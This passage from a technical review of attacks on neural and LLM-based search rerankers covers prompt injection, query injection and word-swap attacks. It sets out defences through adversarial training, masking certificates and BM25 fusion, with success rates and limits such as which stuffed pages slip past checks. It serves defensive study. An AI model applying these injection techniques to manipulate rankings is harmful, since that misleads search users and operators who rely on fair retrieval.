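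They tested the rerankers on the TREC 2019 and 2020 queries, with 100 candidates per query. In the three editing attacks, a search program changed an irrelevant passage over up to 512 rounds, and the attack succeeded if the passage ranked first. As before, injecting a query succeeded if the passage ranked first, and injecting a sentence succeeded if the passage's score rose at all. The table gives success rates in per cent at medium training strength, and average nDCG@10 on clean text over 12 test sets.

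| Training | Random edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Sentence injection | Query injection | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loss only | 94.2 | 97.9 | 93.8 | 21.1 | 3.08 | 0.615 |
| Random edits | 75.6 | 95.2 | 90.7 | 23.0 | 3.05 | 0.621 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2 | 88.3 | 91.4 | 21.8 | 2.96 | 0.615 |
| PGD | 91.1 | 97.6 | 94.9 | 20.1 | 3.29 | 0.622 |
| Injected content | 96.2 | 100 | 95.9 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.619 |
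| Paraphrases | 95.9 | 98.3 | 94.5 | 21.1 | 2.57 | 0.623 |
| Combined | 80.8 | 94.5 | 92.4 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.624 |

Training on injected content cut the success rate of sentence injection from 21.1% to 0.2% and that of query injection from 3.08% to 0.03%, about a hundredfold each. No other defence described here reduced attacks on a pointwise reranker as much. The test and training sentences were different, but both sets came from MS MARCO and Wikipedia.

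The 0.2% means only that an advert almost never raises a page's score. If the owner of the top result adds one and the score falls only slightly, the page can still rank first, and the penalty does not train the model to prevent this.

Average ranking quality rose from 0.615 to 0.619, but nearly all of the gain came from Climate-FEVER, which rose from 0.314 to 0.352. Its queries are claims, so the model may have learned not to reward passages that merely repeat them. On the TREC queries, scores fell from 0.786 to 0.776 for 2019 and from 0.772 to 0.764 for 2020. With weaker or stronger injection training they fell further, by 0.027 to 0.042. The combined version avoided most of this loss, scoring 0.781 for 2019 and 0.778 for 2020.

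Training the reranker against edits didn't reliably protect it against injection, or vice versa. Training on random edits left both injection attacks about as successful as before, and the success rate of sentence injection rose to 28.9% at the weakest setting. Training on injections made the reranker slightly more vulnerable to edits.

The attacker had so many attempts that the high success rates for edits understate how useful those kinds of training are. Random edits needed 122 changes on average to succeed against the basic model and 270 after the model was trained on them. At the strongest setting, only 30.2% succeeded.

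The attacks did not include instruction injection, so these results can't show whether the training helps against it. It might, because an injected instruction is also inserted text. The penalty depends only on scores, so adding instructions to the altered passages would be a small change. Repeated prompt words, which moved passages a long way on monoT5, were not tested separately either.

The combined training took about 40 hours on four H100 processors, or 160 GPU-hours. It requires the model's weights, so customers of a commercial reranking service can't do it themselves. An operator with a zero-shot reranker would have to give up the freedom to change the prompt, or choose a model that happens to resist injected content, as Flan-T5 did with injected instructions.

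### What a robustness certificate guarantees

All the success rates so far are for particular attacks, and a new attack may do better. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every possible change within a stated limit. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives one for rerankers that score a passage many times with different random words masked.

For each candidate, the software makes 50 to 200 copies, masks a fixed share of the words in each at random, and averages the model's scores. An attacker who replaces a few words can influence only the copies in which at least one of them is still visible. If a passage has $T$ words, each copy shows $k$ of them and the attacker replaces $R$, the share of copies affected is

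$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{T-R}{k} \Big/ \binom{T}{k}$$

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the average can't rise by more than $\Delta$, whatever words the attacker chooses.

If each copy of a 50-word passage has 90% of its words masked, five words remain visible. Replacing two words in the passage affects 19% of the copies, and replacing three affects 28%. If the passage ranks eleventh with an average score of 0.40 and the tenth document averages 0.65, replacing two words can raise the passage's score to at most 0.59, so it is guaranteed to stay out of the top ten. Replacing three could raise it to 0.68, so the guarantee covers at most two replaced words.

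This argument depends on heavy masking. Two replaced words affect 64% of copies when 60% of the words are masked, and 91% when 30% are masked. But a model given only five words of a passage has little basis for judging it.

Liu and colleagues report certifying over 20% of the candidates in the top ten against changes to as much as 30% of the text. This figure needs checking because their printed bound divides the permitted rise by the number of possible masks, a factor their proof already includes. For a 50-word passage with five words left unmasked, the extra division would make the bound about two million times smaller. They also tighten the bound by estimating the affected copies' average score from the unaltered passage, although an attacker would choose words that raise that score.

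The claim looks hard to establish without these two steps. Thirty per cent of an average MS MARCO passage is about 17 words, and replacing 17 words affects about 89% of copies even when 90% of the words in each copy are masked. The tenth document would therefore have to score up to 0.89 more than the eleventh.

Even a correct certificate may not cover inserted text, because its proof compares two passages of equal length position by position. Adding one word at the start shifts every later word by one position, so nearly every position counts as changed. A certificate that allows only two changed words can't cover that. The same applies to inserted sentences, queries and instructions.

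In their experiments, Liu and colleagues added text at the start and cut the same amount from the end, which they treat as word replacement. But this shifts the remaining words, so the certificate doesn't cover these tests either.

Random masking worked well as an ordinary defence in those tests. Keyword stuffing succeeded against a BERT reranker in 92.9% of cases without protection, 33.3% with 60% masking and 11.9% with 90%. These figures are labelled defence success rates in the table's heading but discussed as attack success rates in the text. On clean TREC 2019 queries, the underlying model scored 0.712 and the version with 60% masking scored 0.715, so moderate masking seems to do little harm to ranking quality.

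This defence requires much more computation. With 50 to 200 copies of each of 100 candidates, a query takes 5,000 to 20,000 model runs instead of 100. That may be practical for a small pointwise reranker such as BERT, but hardly for a model with billions of parameters. Liu and colleagues tested BERT and the embedding model BGE, not a prompted language model.

### Combining the reranker with BM25

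A second ranker helps if it isn't misled by the same text as the first. BM25 is a suitable second ranker against injected instructions and prompt words, because they usually lower a page's BM25 rank.

Reciprocal rank fusion is a common way to combine two rankings. It uses each document's places, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and ignores the scores:

$$\text{RRF}(d) = \frac{1}{60 + r_1(d)} + \frac{1}{60 + r_2(d)}$$

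The constant 60 is the value used in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), which fuses BM25 with another retrieval method. Because only places count, the reranker can contribute at most 1/61, however far injected text raises its score. The following invented pages show the effect:

| Page | Reranker's place | BM25's place | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
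| Irrelevant, contains the query | 3 | 2 | 0.0320 |
| Useful, shares the query's words | 5 | 8 | 0.0301 |
| Irrelevant, contains an instruction | 1 | 90 | 0.0231 |
| Useful, uses different words | 2 | 90 | 0.0228 |

The page with the instruction drops below the useful page that shares the query's words. But the page that contains the query ranks first, because the inserted words raise its score in both rankers. The useful page that is worded differently from the query falls as far as the page with the instruction. Finding useful pages with different wording is a main reason for using a language model, so this loss would probably be greatest on collections like BRIGHT.

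The weight given to BM25 should depend on how common attacks are. In the worst-case test in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Qwen3-14B scored 0.746 on clean documents and 0.140 when every irrelevant candidate contained an instruction, while BM25 scored 0.506. From these figures, replacing the reranker with BM25 would raise the average score only if more than about 40% of queries suffered the full attack. The test used setwise ranking and didn't combine the two scores, so it doesn't show how well a mixture would do.

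The available experiments on combining rankers concern passages written to mislead first-stage retrieval. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) found that combining BM25 with vector search, which compares embeddings, blocked all of its attacks that used pairs of documents tuned with gradients.

In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), defences worked less well against fluent poisoned passages. The passages reached the top ten in 84.6% of cases without a defence, 73.2% with a small MiniLM reranker and 67.3% with both that reranker and hybrid retrieval. Using a larger MiniLM or monoT5-base instead, without hybrid retrieval, lowered the rate to between 68% and 69%. Reranking added 100 to 200 milliseconds. These experiments use a pointwise reranker to check the results of a retriever under attack. Systems whose reranker is the target need the reverse test, with BM25 as the check, but no published experiment seems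 to have done this.

An operator could also keep the reranker's order and use BM25 only to choose which pages to examine. A page that the reranker ranks first and BM25 ranks 90th may be an excellent answer that uses different words from the query, or it may contain an injected instruction. Sending only such pages to a detector would raise the share of correct flags without demoting every good page that BM25 misses. A page stuffed with the query would rank well in both lists and escape the check, so the operator would still need a reranker trained to disregard inserted queries.
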